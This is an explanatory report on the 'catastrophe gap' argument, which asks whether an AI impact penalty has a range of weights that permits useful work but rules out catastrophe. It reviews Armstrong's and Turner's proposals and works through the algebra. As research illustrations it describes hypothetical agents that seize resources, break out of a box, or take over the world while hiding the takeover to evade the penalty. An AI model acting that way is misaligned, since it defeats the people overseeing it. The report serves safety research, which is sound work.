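# The catastrophe gap argument: whether an impact penalty has a safe range of strengths

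## What an impact penalty is and what its weight does

An impact penalty is a term that a designer adds to an AI agent's objective to lower the agent's score whenever it changes the world. The agent still tries to do well at its task, such as making paperclips or cleaning an office, but if two plans do the task about equally well, it prefers the one that changes the world less. A single number, the penalty weight, sets how much score the agent loses per unit of change.

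Much of the disagreement about impact penalties concerns the penalty's weight. The catastrophe gap argument holds that a designer has plenty of room in choosing it, because the disasters people fear from a powerful agent, such as seizing control of a country, involve far more change than useful work does. If so, some range of weights permits the work and rules out the disasters. Critics reply that no such range exists for work worth doing, or that one may exist but nobody could reliably find it and stay within it.

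### Why penalize impact

A weak AI with a crude goal does little damage, because it will probably pursue the goal the way its designer had in mind. A very powerful AI has more options, and some of those that best satisfy the letter of the goal are terrible. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives three examples. An AI told to make paperclips could take over the Earth's resources and then start on the other planets. An AI told to filter the spam from an email account could shut down the internet. An AI told to cure one person's cancer could kill the patient and destroy every cell in the body.

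Armstrong and Levinstein object to adding the missing conditions to the goal because the list keeps growing. A designer who has written "don't kill anyone" must also rule out imprisonment, then loss of happiness or liberty, and the more influence the AI has, the more conditions it needs. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can attach a penalty to breaking the vase, but a room contains many things like the vase, and it may not be feasible to identify them all. An agent whose goal mentions only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so it will accept a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

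Mathematical models support the worry, under stated assumptions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources in which people value several things and the agent's goal omits some of them. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which pursuing any such goal indefinitely makes people's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies goals that depend only on outcomes and stay fixed once the designer has set them. Under its conditions, virtually every such goal leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and a safe one would require a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

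Many of these stories involve seizing resources because resources help with nearly any goal. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner proves that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions gains power, meaning that it leaves the agent many options. The theorem describes perfectly optimal behavior in an idealized setting, and a separate chapter extends the theory to trained systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results of this type are more likely to predict what real agents do when those agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. An impact penalty would also matter most in that situation.

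An impact penalty is an attempt to prevent harms without having to list them. Amodei and colleagues, who call it an "impact regularizer", argue that it should help even with harms the designer has not thought of, because the present state of the world already reflects human preferences to some extent, and a disruption that nobody asked for is therefore more likely to make things worse than better. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes the hope that teaching an agent to change little will be simpler than teaching it the full range of human values.

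### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as a task score minus a scaled penalty. With one change of letters, it is

**u − λI**

The task score, u, measures how well a plan achieves the goal the designer wrote down. That goal may leave out nearly everything people care about, so a plan that turns a continent into paperclips can have a high u. The impact, I, is a number that a rule called the impact measure assigns to the plan based on how much it changes things compared with doing nothing. The penalty weight, λ, is how much task score the agent subtracts for each unit of impact. The agent calculates u − λI for every available plan and carries out the plan with the highest result.

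Armstrong and Levinstein also put an upper limit on u and want a score close to that limit to be fairly easy to reach, but they put no limit on I. Without a limit on u, the agent could accept an enormous impact in return for an even larger score. In the examples below, u runs from 0 to 1.

The notation varies. Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for the weight and R for the impact. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) divides the impact by N × ImpactUnit, where N is a number the designer picks and ImpactUnit is the impact of some small reference action, so N × ImpactUnit equals 1/λ. Turner's notation from 2020 divides the impact by a single number R, which also equals 1/λ and is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's R. Raising N or Turner's R therefore lowers λ and makes the agent bolder. The rest of this report uses only λ.

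The weight λ is the amount of reward the agent loses per unit of impact, so its value means nothing until the unit is known. If a designer switches to a measure that multiplies every plan's impact score by ten, λ has to shrink to a tenth to leave the agent's choices unchanged. The reference action ties the unit to a familiar event, which gives λ some meaning. In their simulations, Turner and colleagues set the unit to one-hundredth of the penalty for shutting down, and N is roughly the number of these units that cancels one point of reward.

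### Two kinds of impact measure

According to Naiff and Goel, any impact measure needs a default world to compare against, a way to measure the distance from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do. Proposals differ most in how they define this distance.

One kind measures change in the world itself. Armstrong and Levinstein take as their default the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make sense of that possibility, they imagine that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the future it expects if the signal got through with the future it would expect if the signal had failed. Because every action moves atoms, they describe each future by coarse variables instead of atom by atom, and they think this would take millions of variables, if not billions. Their examples are the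 air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Impact is how much switching the AI on changes the probabilities of the variables' values. The variables don't have to matter to anyone, because the hope is that an AI cannot gain great power over the world without upsetting at least some of them.

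Probabilities matter here because small causes can have large effects that nobody could foresee. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter picks a different candidate partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits. The outcome changes history, but Armstrong and Levinstein want the breakfast to count as low impact, since any number of trivial events could have tipped the same vote. They therefore count only the changes that someone could have predicted.

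The other kind of measure is based on what the agent is able to do. Turner and colleagues define an agent's *attainable utility* for a goal as how well it could achieve that goal from its current situation, and they treat a change in attainable utility as the sign of impact. Their example is a household robot whose task is vacuuming. If it topples the dining table to clean underneath, it becomes less able to set the table. If it happens to switch on a stove burner, it becomes better able to make an omelet. Both changes are signs of impact, even though neither goal is related to vacuuming.

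The calculation goes goal by goal. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it has no instruction to pursue. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could do if it took the action it is considering and then devoted itself to that goal, and how well it could do if it first did nothing for a step. It takes the size of the difference, ignoring the sign, and adds up the results:

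I(action) = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the attainable utility for the i-th auxiliary goal. Suppose toppling the table lowers the table-setting figure from 0.9 to 0.4, and bumping the stove on the way raises the omelet figure from 0.6 to 0.7. The impact is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A whole plan's impact is the total over its steps, with later steps discounted if the task score discounts them too.

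The penalty counts gains as well as losses, even though a robot that gets better at omelets has harmed nobody, because it is meant to discourage agents from gaining power. An agent that acquires money, computers or control over people becomes better at almost every goal at once, so the gains add up to a large penalty. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize this. The auxiliary goals need not resemble human values. In the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used for testing, randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behavior.

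Both kinds of measure have known loopholes, and people disagree about whether real catastrophes would score high on either. The formula is the same whichever measure is used to calculate I.

### What happens as the weight changes

With a very large λ, the agent does nothing. Inaction has no impact and therefore no penalty, so its result is 0, assuming its task score is also 0. Every other plan has a limited score and some impact, however slight, so a large enough λ pushes its result below 0. Armstrong and Levinstein start with this AI, which is safe because it never acts, and ask how far λ can safely be lowered.

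With a very small λ, the penalty is too slight to affect the choice between plans whose scores differ noticeably. The agent picks the plan with the highest task score, as it would without a penalty, so the original reasons for wanting one still apply. The formula is still in use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply it to agents built on language models. Here too, a weight of zero leaves the agent unconstrained, and a large enough weight makes it choose a default action every time.

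Between the weakest and strongest penalties, more caution usually makes an agent somewhat less useful. In an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favors for one another, and some requests were traps that could damage an absent team's work. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm among the trap requests from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favors the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who had asked for help fell by the same margin. The penalty reduced help as well as harm even though it targeted a harm the experimenters had already identified, which is easier than penalizing impact in general.

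So a designer needs to know whether there is a *safe band*, meaning a range of weights between the two ends at which the agent does useful work safely.

Suppose the agent runs a paperclip factory and has three possible plans. It can do nothing (inaction). It can improve the production line, which does the task well enough for its owner and seriously harms nobody (the useful plan). Or it can seize control of the world's steel and of anyone who objects (the catastrophe). The catastrophe gets the full task score because the score counts only paperclips.

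"Catastrophe" needs to mean more than harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from how well things would go, by human preferences, if nobody deployed an agent at all. An agent that leaves people worse off than that has done harm, but even a robot that breaks a vase does this. They add a second, far lower reference point, which is how well things would go if events had no connection with human preferences. An outcome is catastrophic to the degree that it falls from the first level toward the second, which in the cases they discuss means undoing what human activity has built up. Seizing the world's steel would be a long way down that scale, unlike denting a machine in the factory.

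In this example, inaction has a task score of 0 and an impact of 0, the useful plan has a score of 0.5 and an impact of 1, and the catastrophe has a score of 1 and an impact of 10. The last three columns show u − λI at three weights, with the agent's choice in bold.

| Plan | u | I | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | **0.3** | 0.49 |
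| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 | −9 | −1 | **0.9** |

At λ = 1, the penalty subtracts a full point for each unit of impact. The useful plan earns half a point on the task and loses a full point to the penalty, so the agent stays idle and the factory gains nothing from it. At λ = 0.2, the useful plan loses 0.2 and keeps 0.3. The catastrophe loses 2 points from a task score that cannot exceed 1, so it is worse than doing nothing. At λ = 0.01, the catastrophe's ten units of impact subtract only 0.1, much less than the extra half point it earns on the task, so the agent takes the steel.

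In this example, the useful plan wins at every weight in a range around 0.2, and at each end of the range it ties with one of the other two plans. The scores and impacts are invented, and so is the tenfold ratio of the catastrophe's impact to the useful plan's. That ratio is the catastrophe gap, which gives the argument its name.

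## The case for a wide safe band: catastrophes take far more power than useful work

The tenfold ratio in the factory example is only an assumption, so the catastrophe gap argument needs a reason to think that real catastrophes score far higher than real work. Its defenders developed one between 2012 and 2020, mostly in blog posts and the comments under them.

### Why a huge penalty need not lead to huge power

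*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) counts an AI as low impact if knowing its goal, or even knowing that it exists, makes little difference to what one should expect. A superintelligent AI with the goal of tiling the universe with smiley faces is the opposite case, because its goal is the most important fact anyone can know about the future. The AI in the post scores for making up to a thousand paperclips and gains nothing from more. Its penalty, an early version of Armstrong and Levinstein's, is based on shifts in the probabilities of a very long list of measurements. Armstrong writes that because the task score has a ceiling, all that remains is to weight the score against the penalty so that the AI accomplishes something small and leaves the universe alone.

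Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligent AI, objected in the comments that any action has side effects that spread and grow, and that an AI facing a large penalty would want to cancel them. He argued that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back toward the path it would have taken without the AI. If so, a heavier penalty gives the AI a stronger motive to seize control.

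Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Armstrong thanks in the post, was also pessimistic about the proposal but thought this objection failed. The AI can always do nothing and incur no penalty. If the task score runs from 0 to 1, any plan with an expected penalty above 1 is worse than doing nothing, so the AI will never choose it. The designer therefore needs a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1, while leaving some other course of action with a positive score after the penalty.

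The factory example meets this condition over a range of weights. The catastrophe has an impact of 10, so its penalty is at least 1 at any weight of 0.1 or more. Its task score cannot exceed 1, so that penalty is enough to cancel it, and nobody has to work out the exact score. The useful plan has a task score of 0.5 and an impact of 1, so its total is positive at any weight below 0.5. Between those two weights, the useful plan wins.

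Christiano's reply assumes that inaction incurs no penalty, which another commenter doubted. If the AI stays silent, its disappointed makers will probably build a different one, and that changes the future too. Armstrong's design avoids this problem. A random event might erase the AI's output, much as the unstable gas in the 2015 version might block the start signal, and the penalty measures impact against what would happen after an erasure. If the AI outputs nothing, its makers see what they would have seen after an erasure and react the same way, so the impact is zero.

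Much of the remaining discussion was about side effects. Yudkowsky imagined someone asking an AI whether a computer program ever halts. The answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this and, to cancel its impact, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Christiano answered that, as with the voter's breakfast, only changes the AI can predict count. A sneeze is one of an enormous number of small causes and leaves the hurricane's probability almost unchanged, so the AI has nothing to cancel.

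The commenter wedrifid then replaced the sneeze with an effect that an AI could foresee. Suppose the AI's answer would prove a theorem that would lead to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The AI can predict that its answer will transform the world. Yudkowsky endorsed the example and thought a single predictable effect of this kind was enough to revive the objection.

The ceiling on the task score does not rule out an AI that conquers the world to hold every measurement steady. Such an AI might end up with a low penalty, so the measure has to register the conquest itself. Armstrong proposed scoring each plan by its largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI could not avoid the penalty by seizing the world and then putting all the measurements back. Armstrong also wanted a deviation in any one measurement to count in full, even if all the others looked normal. Armstrong's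 main stated worry was that people might not find enough good measurements to cover all the ways an AI could misbehave.

Christiano, who first explained why a penalty could work, ended up defending a much narrower case. The AI sits in a sealed box, it loses score only for effects outside the box during the next hour, and its owners destroy everything except its answer before they read it. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure contributed anything, since the short time limit and the destruction of the computer seemed to provide all the safety. Christiano agreed that the scheme was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box, and he was more skeptical than Armstrong that an impact measure could permit real tasks.

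### Armstrong's three plans

Armstrong tried the idea on a detailed example in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013). A box contains machinery that an AI could use to build a paperclip or to take over the universe. One hour after the start, a bomb destroys everything inside. A cloud of chaotically moving antimatter gas surrounds the box and scrambles any trace of small events inside the box. Armstrong assumes that the AI could easily get out if it wanted to, and the gas is not meant to hold it in.

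A "master" AI can affect the world only by writing the program for a "disciple" AI, which can act. After half an hour, a random process with even odds either installs the program or leaves the disciple switched off. The master estimates the probability of every way the world could be from some time after the explosion onward, first assuming the program is installed and then assuming it is not. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. The task score is 1 if the disciple makes at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise.

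Armstrong sorts the programs that the master could write into three kinds:

| What the disciple does | Task score (u) | Impact (I) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Builds a paperclip or two and not much else | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Optimizes the universe | Very close to 1 | "Hopefully very high" |

One paperclip is easy to make, so optimizing the universe raises the task score only slightly, by making success a little more certain. Even a moderate penalty should therefore rule it out. But the high impact in the last row is an assumption, as the word "hopefully" indicates.

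Armstrong also gives a reason to expect that underestimating the AI's intelligence would be a safe mistake. The example assumes that the master cannot trace the consequences of small events through the chaotic gas. If that is exactly true, building a paperclip has no impact. If the master is smarter than its designers thought, it will foresee some small difference that the paperclip makes. The paperclip's penalty then rises above zero, and doing nothing becomes more attractive. Armstrong would choose a weight at which an AI of the expected intelligence is just able to act, so that a smarter one does nothing and the only loss is a paperclip.

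A commenter pointed out that greater intelligence might also help the AI evade the penalty. If anyone wants the paperclip, its existence will change what people do, so making it has a large impact. A clever AI could evade the penalty by making the paperclip and then carefully taking over the universe so that nobody ever finds out about either. A penalty weight heavy enough to prevent this cover-up might also prevent the paperclip, in which case no weight would allow the paperclip while preventing the takeover.

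Armstrong replied that the penalty covers every difference the AI can detect, whether or not people notice it. An AI could not plan a takeover if it could not tell a world it had taken over from one it had left alone. This is a fair defense of the high score for takeovers, although the commenter still thought a careful enough cover-up might score low. The reply does not show that a useful paperclip would score low. In Armstrong's example, nobody watches the AI and the bomb destroys the paperclip. Armstrong left for later how to get useful work out of such a system.

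### Penalizing power

Alexander Turner approached that question by changing what the penalty counts. In *Reframing Impact*, an illustrated series of posts from 2019 and 2020, Turner compares measures of physical change to tripwires. The designer hopes that an AI can't have a large effect on people without touching one. But the AI is still looking for a way past them, and nobody can be sure it won't find one. Physical change is also a poor guide to what people care about. Rearranging unreachable stars would change the physical world enormously without affecting anyone.

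According to Turner, people feel an impact when their ability to get what they want changes. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys this ability. Some events destroy it for nearly everyone, whatever they want. For example, an asteroid strike would leave people, AIs and trout much less able to achieve their goals.

Power matters because one agent's gain can reduce everyone else's power. In Turner's example, someone seizes a settlement you have built, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. The new owner can do almost anything with the land, including giving it back, while you can do almost nothing with it. The owner doesn't have to wish you harm. Turner argues that even two agents with identical instructions to gain power would fight, since each could gain more by removing the other.

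The resulting claim, which Turner calls the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, is that the best plan for achieving an unaligned goal tends to be catastrophic, because gaining power helps to achieve the goal. An unaligned goal here is one that an agent could pursue perfectly without doing what people want. The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people who keep control of the future can still make it go reasonably well, because with enough time, energy and competence they can recover from most losses. The second is that realistic agents would take control away from people only to achieve some goal of their own.

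Turner acknowledges exceptions. An agent that valued harm for its own sake could aim at disaster directly, and an AI that mismanaged a power grid might trigger a nuclear war by accident. But Turner claims that when a catastrophic plan is the best way to pursue a goal, the reason is usually that the plan gains power. One reader noted that the wording of the conjecture goes further, suggesting that unaligned goals usually lead to catastrophe. The catastrophe gap argument needs only Turner's narrower claim.

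If the conjecture is true, a designer can make an agent safer without describing people or their values to it. Turner imagines an agent that receives a reward for its task minus a scaled penalty for how much its actions change its own power. He treats this as an idealized form of attainable utility preservation (AUP), distinct from any particular formula. An idealized AUP agent tasked with making paperclips would not build lots of factories or copy itself, because either would make it more powerful. It would not stay idle either, because that produces no paperclips. Turner expects it to find a narrow improvement to the production process, similar to the useful plan in the factory example.

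The idealized penalty also avoids the problems Armstrong's commenters discussed in 2012. The agent considers only its own abilities, so nobody has to list measurements or decide which hurricanes the agent is responsible for. If an agent took over the world to cancel its side effects, it would gain power, so the penalty would still apply even if every measurement stayed the same.

### The tenfold claim

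Turner asks for an impact measure that is easy to specify, assigns high impact to catastrophes and assigns low impact to reasonable plans. Idealized AUP is easy to specify because it doesn't refer to human values. It assigns high impact to catastrophes if the conjecture is true, and low impact to reasonable plans if most realistic tasks can be done well without gaining much power.

An impact measure has a catastrophe gap if it assigns much more impact to catastrophes than to reasonable plans. At the end of the series, Turner explains that a designer could use this gap by starting with a strong penalty and steadily weakening it until the agent chooses a reasonable plan. This avoids catastrophe if catastrophes require, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable plans do. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), a post in the same series under Turner's pen name,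 gives the theorem behind this claim. It shows how a large enough ratio between the two guarantees a safe band of a certain width.

Ten is only an illustration, and Turner does not estimate how much power any particular catastrophe or job would require. The case for a large ratio comes from comparing the two kinds of plan. To seize a country, an agent must become able to overcome everyone who would resist, and an agent with that ability could achieve a great many other goals as well. After improving a production line, an agent can do roughly what it could do before. When a reader predicted that an AUP agent would make very few paperclips, Turner doubted that even a few paperclip factories would count as a large impact. Turner also expected such agents to compete well on tasks of limited scope, such as putting apples on plates, doing construction work and perhaps answering questions.

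Turner gives two reasons to expect useful work from an agent whose power cannot grow much. The agent can learn something about what people want even from a crude goal, since someone who asks for paperclips presumably needs some. And people can still switch off an agent that has not gained power over them, which gives it a reason to keep their approval. Turner would not expect the agent to do some jobs, such as protecting the world single-handedly from other dangerous AIs, because that takes power and the penalty limits an agent with good intentions as much as one with bad ones.

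At the end of the series, Turner gave the catastrophic convergence conjecture a 70% chance of being true, and idealized AUP an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe if the conjecture is true. Together these imply a chance of about 60% that both hold. Turner gave only a 25% chance that catastrophe avoidance has a simple closed-form solution, meaning a formula that would be safe for an agent that actually pursued it. This lower figure fits Turner's view at the time that nobody had yet fully turned the concept into a working method. Turner was more confident about less ambitious uses, giving a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves the side-effect problem for a very wide range of real tasks, so long as the agents are less capable than humans.

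### What the argument assumes

The argument combines four premises:

1. A catastrophe requires the agent to gain a great deal of power.
2. Useful work requires the agent to gain little power.
3. The impact measure gives large gains in power high scores and small gains low scores.
4. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of u − λI.

Turner's theorems on power-seeking give some support to the idea that catastrophe and power go together. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this type, including a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. The dispute has less bearing on the gap than it might seem to, because the theorems are about whether agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power, while the argument requires that an agent could not cause a catastrophe without gaining power. If Thorstad is right, designers have less reason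 to want a penalty, but a takeover still requires as much power. The power-grid accident is a more direct problem for the argument, because the AI causes a disaster without gaining any power.

The idealized penalty treats the agent's gain in power as a sign of other people's loss. A designer could also work with people's power directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective that makes an AI increase human power over the long term, with an aversion to inequality and risk, and manage the balance of power between people and AI. In principle, this objective would count a disaster as a loss if it left people helpless, even if nobody gained power. But the designer has to account for a wide variety of possible human goals, as well as social norms and people's limited rationality, which Turner's penalty was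 meant to make unnecessary.

The claim that useful work needs little power has the least support. Turner's examples are mostly modest tasks, and in the comments Turner accepted that impact measures make agents considerably less competitive, which puts pressure on developers to relax them. The argument also needs a measure that tracks power. Idealized AUP does this by definition, but a designer has to use an actual formula, and someone would have to show that the formula tracks power too.

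Turner later rejected the usual reason for believing that a trained agent would maximize the penalized score. In a note added to the post on the conjecture, Turner calls it a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, and writes that the reward often works more like a setting for how much each training example changes the system. Subtracting a penalty from the reward therefore does not guarantee that the trained agent will subtract it when comparing plans. The note does not cover how much power a catastrophe takes, so the gap could still be as wide as Turner supposed in 2020. But a wide gap alone would not show that an agent trained with the penalty would choose the useful plan.

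## The conditions under which a gap gives a safe band

In the factory example, a tenfold gap in impact left room for a safe band. Whether a band exists also depends on the plans' task scores, so a threefold gap is sometimes enough and a tenfold gap is sometimes too small. With only three plans, we can derive the exact condition in a few lines of algebra.

### Three plans

The useful plan has task score u_s and impact I_s, and the catastrophe has task score u_c and impact I_c. Inaction has a score and an impact of 0. The agent carries out whichever plan has the highest u − λI, so it chooses the useful plan only if that plan beats both the catastrophe and inaction.

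It beats inaction if u_s − λI_s is greater than 0, which means

**λ < u_s / I_s**

It beats the catastrophe if u_s − λI_s is greater than u_c − λI_c. Collecting the λ terms on one side gives λ(I_c − I_s) > u_c − u_s. As long as the catastrophe has the higher impact, this means

**λ > (u_c − u_s) / (I_c − I_s)**

The safe band lies between these two values. In the factory, the lower edge is (1 − 0.5) / (10 − 1), or about 0.056, and the upper edge is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, nine times as large.

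The upper edge of the band is the score the useful plan earns per unit of impact. If the penalty per unit is higher than this, the agent does better by staying idle. The lower edge is the extra score per extra unit of impact that the agent would earn by switching from the useful plan to the catastrophe. If the penalty per unit is lower than this, the agent does better by switching.

A band exists only if the lower edge is below the upper one. Multiplying out that inequality and canceling the term common to both sides leaves

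**I_c / I_s > u_c / u_s**

The gap in impact has to be larger than the gap in task score. In the factory, the catastrophe has ten times the impact of the useful plan and only twice the score, so the condition holds easily.

There would be no safe band if the useful plan scored too low. Suppose the improvement to the production line earned a score of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The catastrophe would then have ten times the score as well as ten times the impact, and both edges of the band would be at 0.1. All three plans tie at zero at that weight, while the agent takes the steel at any lower weight and does nothing at any higher one. If the improvement earned 0.9, the band would run from 0.011 to 0.9, an 81-fold range. The gap in impact is tenfold in all of these cases, so a designer who knows only the gap can't tell whether a safe band exists.

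On a graph with impact on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis, inaction is at the origin and the catastrophe is far to the right. Some penalty weight makes the useful plan the best option exactly when the plan lies above the straight line between those two points.

The band has an upper edge because useful work has an impact too. Engineers often use a simpler penalty, which applies only when a system fails. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study controllers that must keep a machine out of a set of failure states. They prove that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty makes the best controller avoid failure whenever it can, and that every larger penalty works as well. The safe plan then has I_s = 0, so the condition λ < u_s / I_s no longer applies and the band has no upper edge. A designer who is unsure how big the penalty should be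 can pick an enormous one, although Massiani and colleagues note that this can cause numerical trouble in practice. With an impact penalty, an enormous weight leaves the agent idle, but the designer doesn't have to say in advance what counts as failure.

### A rule that needs only the impacts

To calculate the lower edge exactly, the designer has to know the catastrophic plan's task score. Christiano's 2012 rule is cruder but doesn't require that score. Under the rule, task scores lie between 0 and 1, so any plan with λI above 1 ranks below inaction.

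In the factory, the crude rule raises the lower edge from 0.056 to 0.1 and cuts the band from a ninefold range to a fivefold one. The weights it excludes, between 0.056 and 0.1, are safe only while the agent has a useful plan that scores higher than the catastrophe. At λ = 0.08, for example, the useful plan scores 0.42 and the catastrophe scores 0.2, so the agent improves the production line. If a fire destroys the line, the agent compares 0.2 for the catastrophe with 0 for doing nothing, and it seizes the steel. With a weight above 0.1, it would do nothing.

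Overman and Bayati prove a more general version. They compare each action with a default action, which need not be inaction. If B is the most that any action can gain over the default, and every harmful action has an impact of at least κ, then a weight of B/κ or more excludes all harmful actions. With B = 1 and κ = 10, that weight is again 0.1. In their impact measure, each overseer scores both the action and the default, and the impact is the sum of the differences between the two scores. Both scores can be wrong, so errors in the overseers' scores can reduce κ by up to twice their total. If the errors add up to 1, κ can be as low as 8, so the designer needs a weight of 0.125.

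The agent always chooses the default if the penalty strength is at or above the largest ratio, across all actions, of gain over the default to impact. In the factory, this ratio is 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the agent takes an action that is not catastrophic, but these two thresholds don't establish that the action is worthwhile.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a similar inequality in its design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, including an AUP-style penalty and a task score that lies between −B and B and so can change by at most 2B. Nayebi requires the penalty's weight, divided by the task's weight, to exceed 2B divided by the smallest penalty that counts as a violation. This bound has the same form as B/κ, but here every measurable impact counts as a violation, and in the one-round game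 that Nayebi analyzes, the best policy has a measured impact of exactly zero. A rule that strict would also forbid the factory's useful plan.

### Many plans

A real agent has far more than three plans, and some may do part of the job or do it clumsily. TurnTrout's 2020 post covers any finite set of plans and describes what happens as a designer gradually lowers the weight from a very large value.

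One of its examples is a choice between three jobs. Mowing a lawn takes one hour and pays $20, tending a garden takes one hour and pays $15, and a newspaper route takes four hours and pays $45. Pay corresponds to the task score and hours to the impact, so the penalty weight is what an hour of your time is worth to you. Nobody would choose the garden, because mowing pays more and takes no longer (in the post's terms, mowing *dominates* it).

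The newspaper route pays $25 more than mowing but takes three more hours, so it is the better choice only when an hour of your time is worth less than $8.33. The route breaks even at $11.25 an hour, when its four hours are worth exactly the $45 it pays, but mowing leaves you $8.75 ahead at that rate.

This comparison is the post's *domination criterion*. A plan with a higher score and a higher impact overtakes another when λ falls below the extra score divided by the extra impact. The lower edge of the factory's band is one such ratio.

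The drop from $11.25 to $8.33 illustrates a theorem that TurnTrout summarizes as "deals get worse over time". The newspaper route's average rate, measured from doing nothing, is a weighted average of $20 an hour for the first hour, which you could have spent mowing, and the rate for the remaining three hours. Mowing pays more than the average, so the remaining hours must pay less. In general, once an agent has taken up a plan with a better rate, the weight has to fall further before the agent switches to a more impactful plan than it would have if the agent had kept its original choice. In the factory example, the catastrophe would overtake inaction at a weight of 0.1, but it doesn't overtake the useful plan until the weight falls to 0.056.

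When there are many plans, the agent begins with the least impactful one, or the highest-scoring of these if several tie. As the weight λ falls, each switch takes it to a plan with both a higher score and a higher impact, until it reaches a plan with the highest score of all. It never returns to a plan it has abandoned, because each plan's result, u − λI, is a straight line when plotted against λ, and a line that has dropped below another cannot cross it again.

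Some plans are not chosen at any penalty weight, even though no other plan dominates them. On a graph of score against impact, each of these plans lies below a straight line joining two others. It adds so little score for its extra impact that, once the weight is low enough for it to beat the lower-impact plan on the line, the higher-impact plan beats both.

If the designer could list every plan, finding the safe band would be a routine calculation. The designer would start with the least impactful plan, find which plan overtakes it first as the penalty weakens, and repeat from there. But a capable agent has too many plans to list, so the designer needs a guarantee that covers plans nobody has thought of.

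A guarantee about one particular plan is nearly worthless. Suppose a good plan scores 0.5 and another scores a ten-millionth less but has slightly lower impact. The agent may stay with the second plan until the penalty's weight is tiny. TurnTrout calculates that if a computer stores the scores as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the guarantee for a single plan can be too loose by a factor of about ten million. But the designer doesn't care which of the two plans the agent picks, so it makes more sense to ask when the agent will choose *some* satisfactory plan.

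### The buffer and the four numbers

It also matters how many penalty strengths work, not just whether one does. In their paper on fixed goals, Marklund and colleagues study a related setting, where the penalty measures how far an agent's choice of policy strays from what someone would choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They prove that, under a weak condition, however little the designer can tell the agent, some goal and penalty strength let the agent do better than that uninformed choice. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, doesn't establish how wide the range of good strengths is, and it would be little help to a designer who had to hit a single value exactly.

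The *buffer*, α, measures the width of the safe band. As the designer lowers the weight, the agent is sure to have reached a satisfactory plan by one weight, and no catastrophe can win above a second, lower weight. The agent has a buffer of α if the first weight is at least 1 + α times the second. With a buffer of 1, the designer can halve the weight after reaching satisfactory plans without letting a catastrophe win. The factory's ninefold band has a buffer of 8.

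The buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the unit of impact. For the same reason, the designer can't use it to locate the band, and choosing a first weight is a separate problem.

To guarantee a buffer, the designer supplies four numbers:

- I_cat, an impact that every catastrophe reaches or exceeds
- I_sat, an impact that no satisfactory plan exceeds, leaving aside plans that others dominate
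- u_low, the lowest task score that counts as satisfactory
- u_high, the top of the range of satisfactory scores

With task scores between 0 and 1, the simple form of the theorem guarantees a buffer of α if

**(I_cat / I_sat) × (u_high − u_low) ≥ 1 + α**

The proof puts a limit on each edge of the band. For the upper edge, it compares a plan that scores u_high and has an impact of at most I_sat with an inadequate plan, one that scores below u_low. The inadequate plan scores at least u_high − u_low less, and its penalty is smaller by at most λ × I_sat, even if it has no impact. So no inadequate plan can be optimal when λ is below (u_high − u_low) / I_sat. For the lower edge, the crude rule is enough, since no catastrophic plan can be optimal when λ is above 1 / I_cat. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives the left-hand side of the formula.

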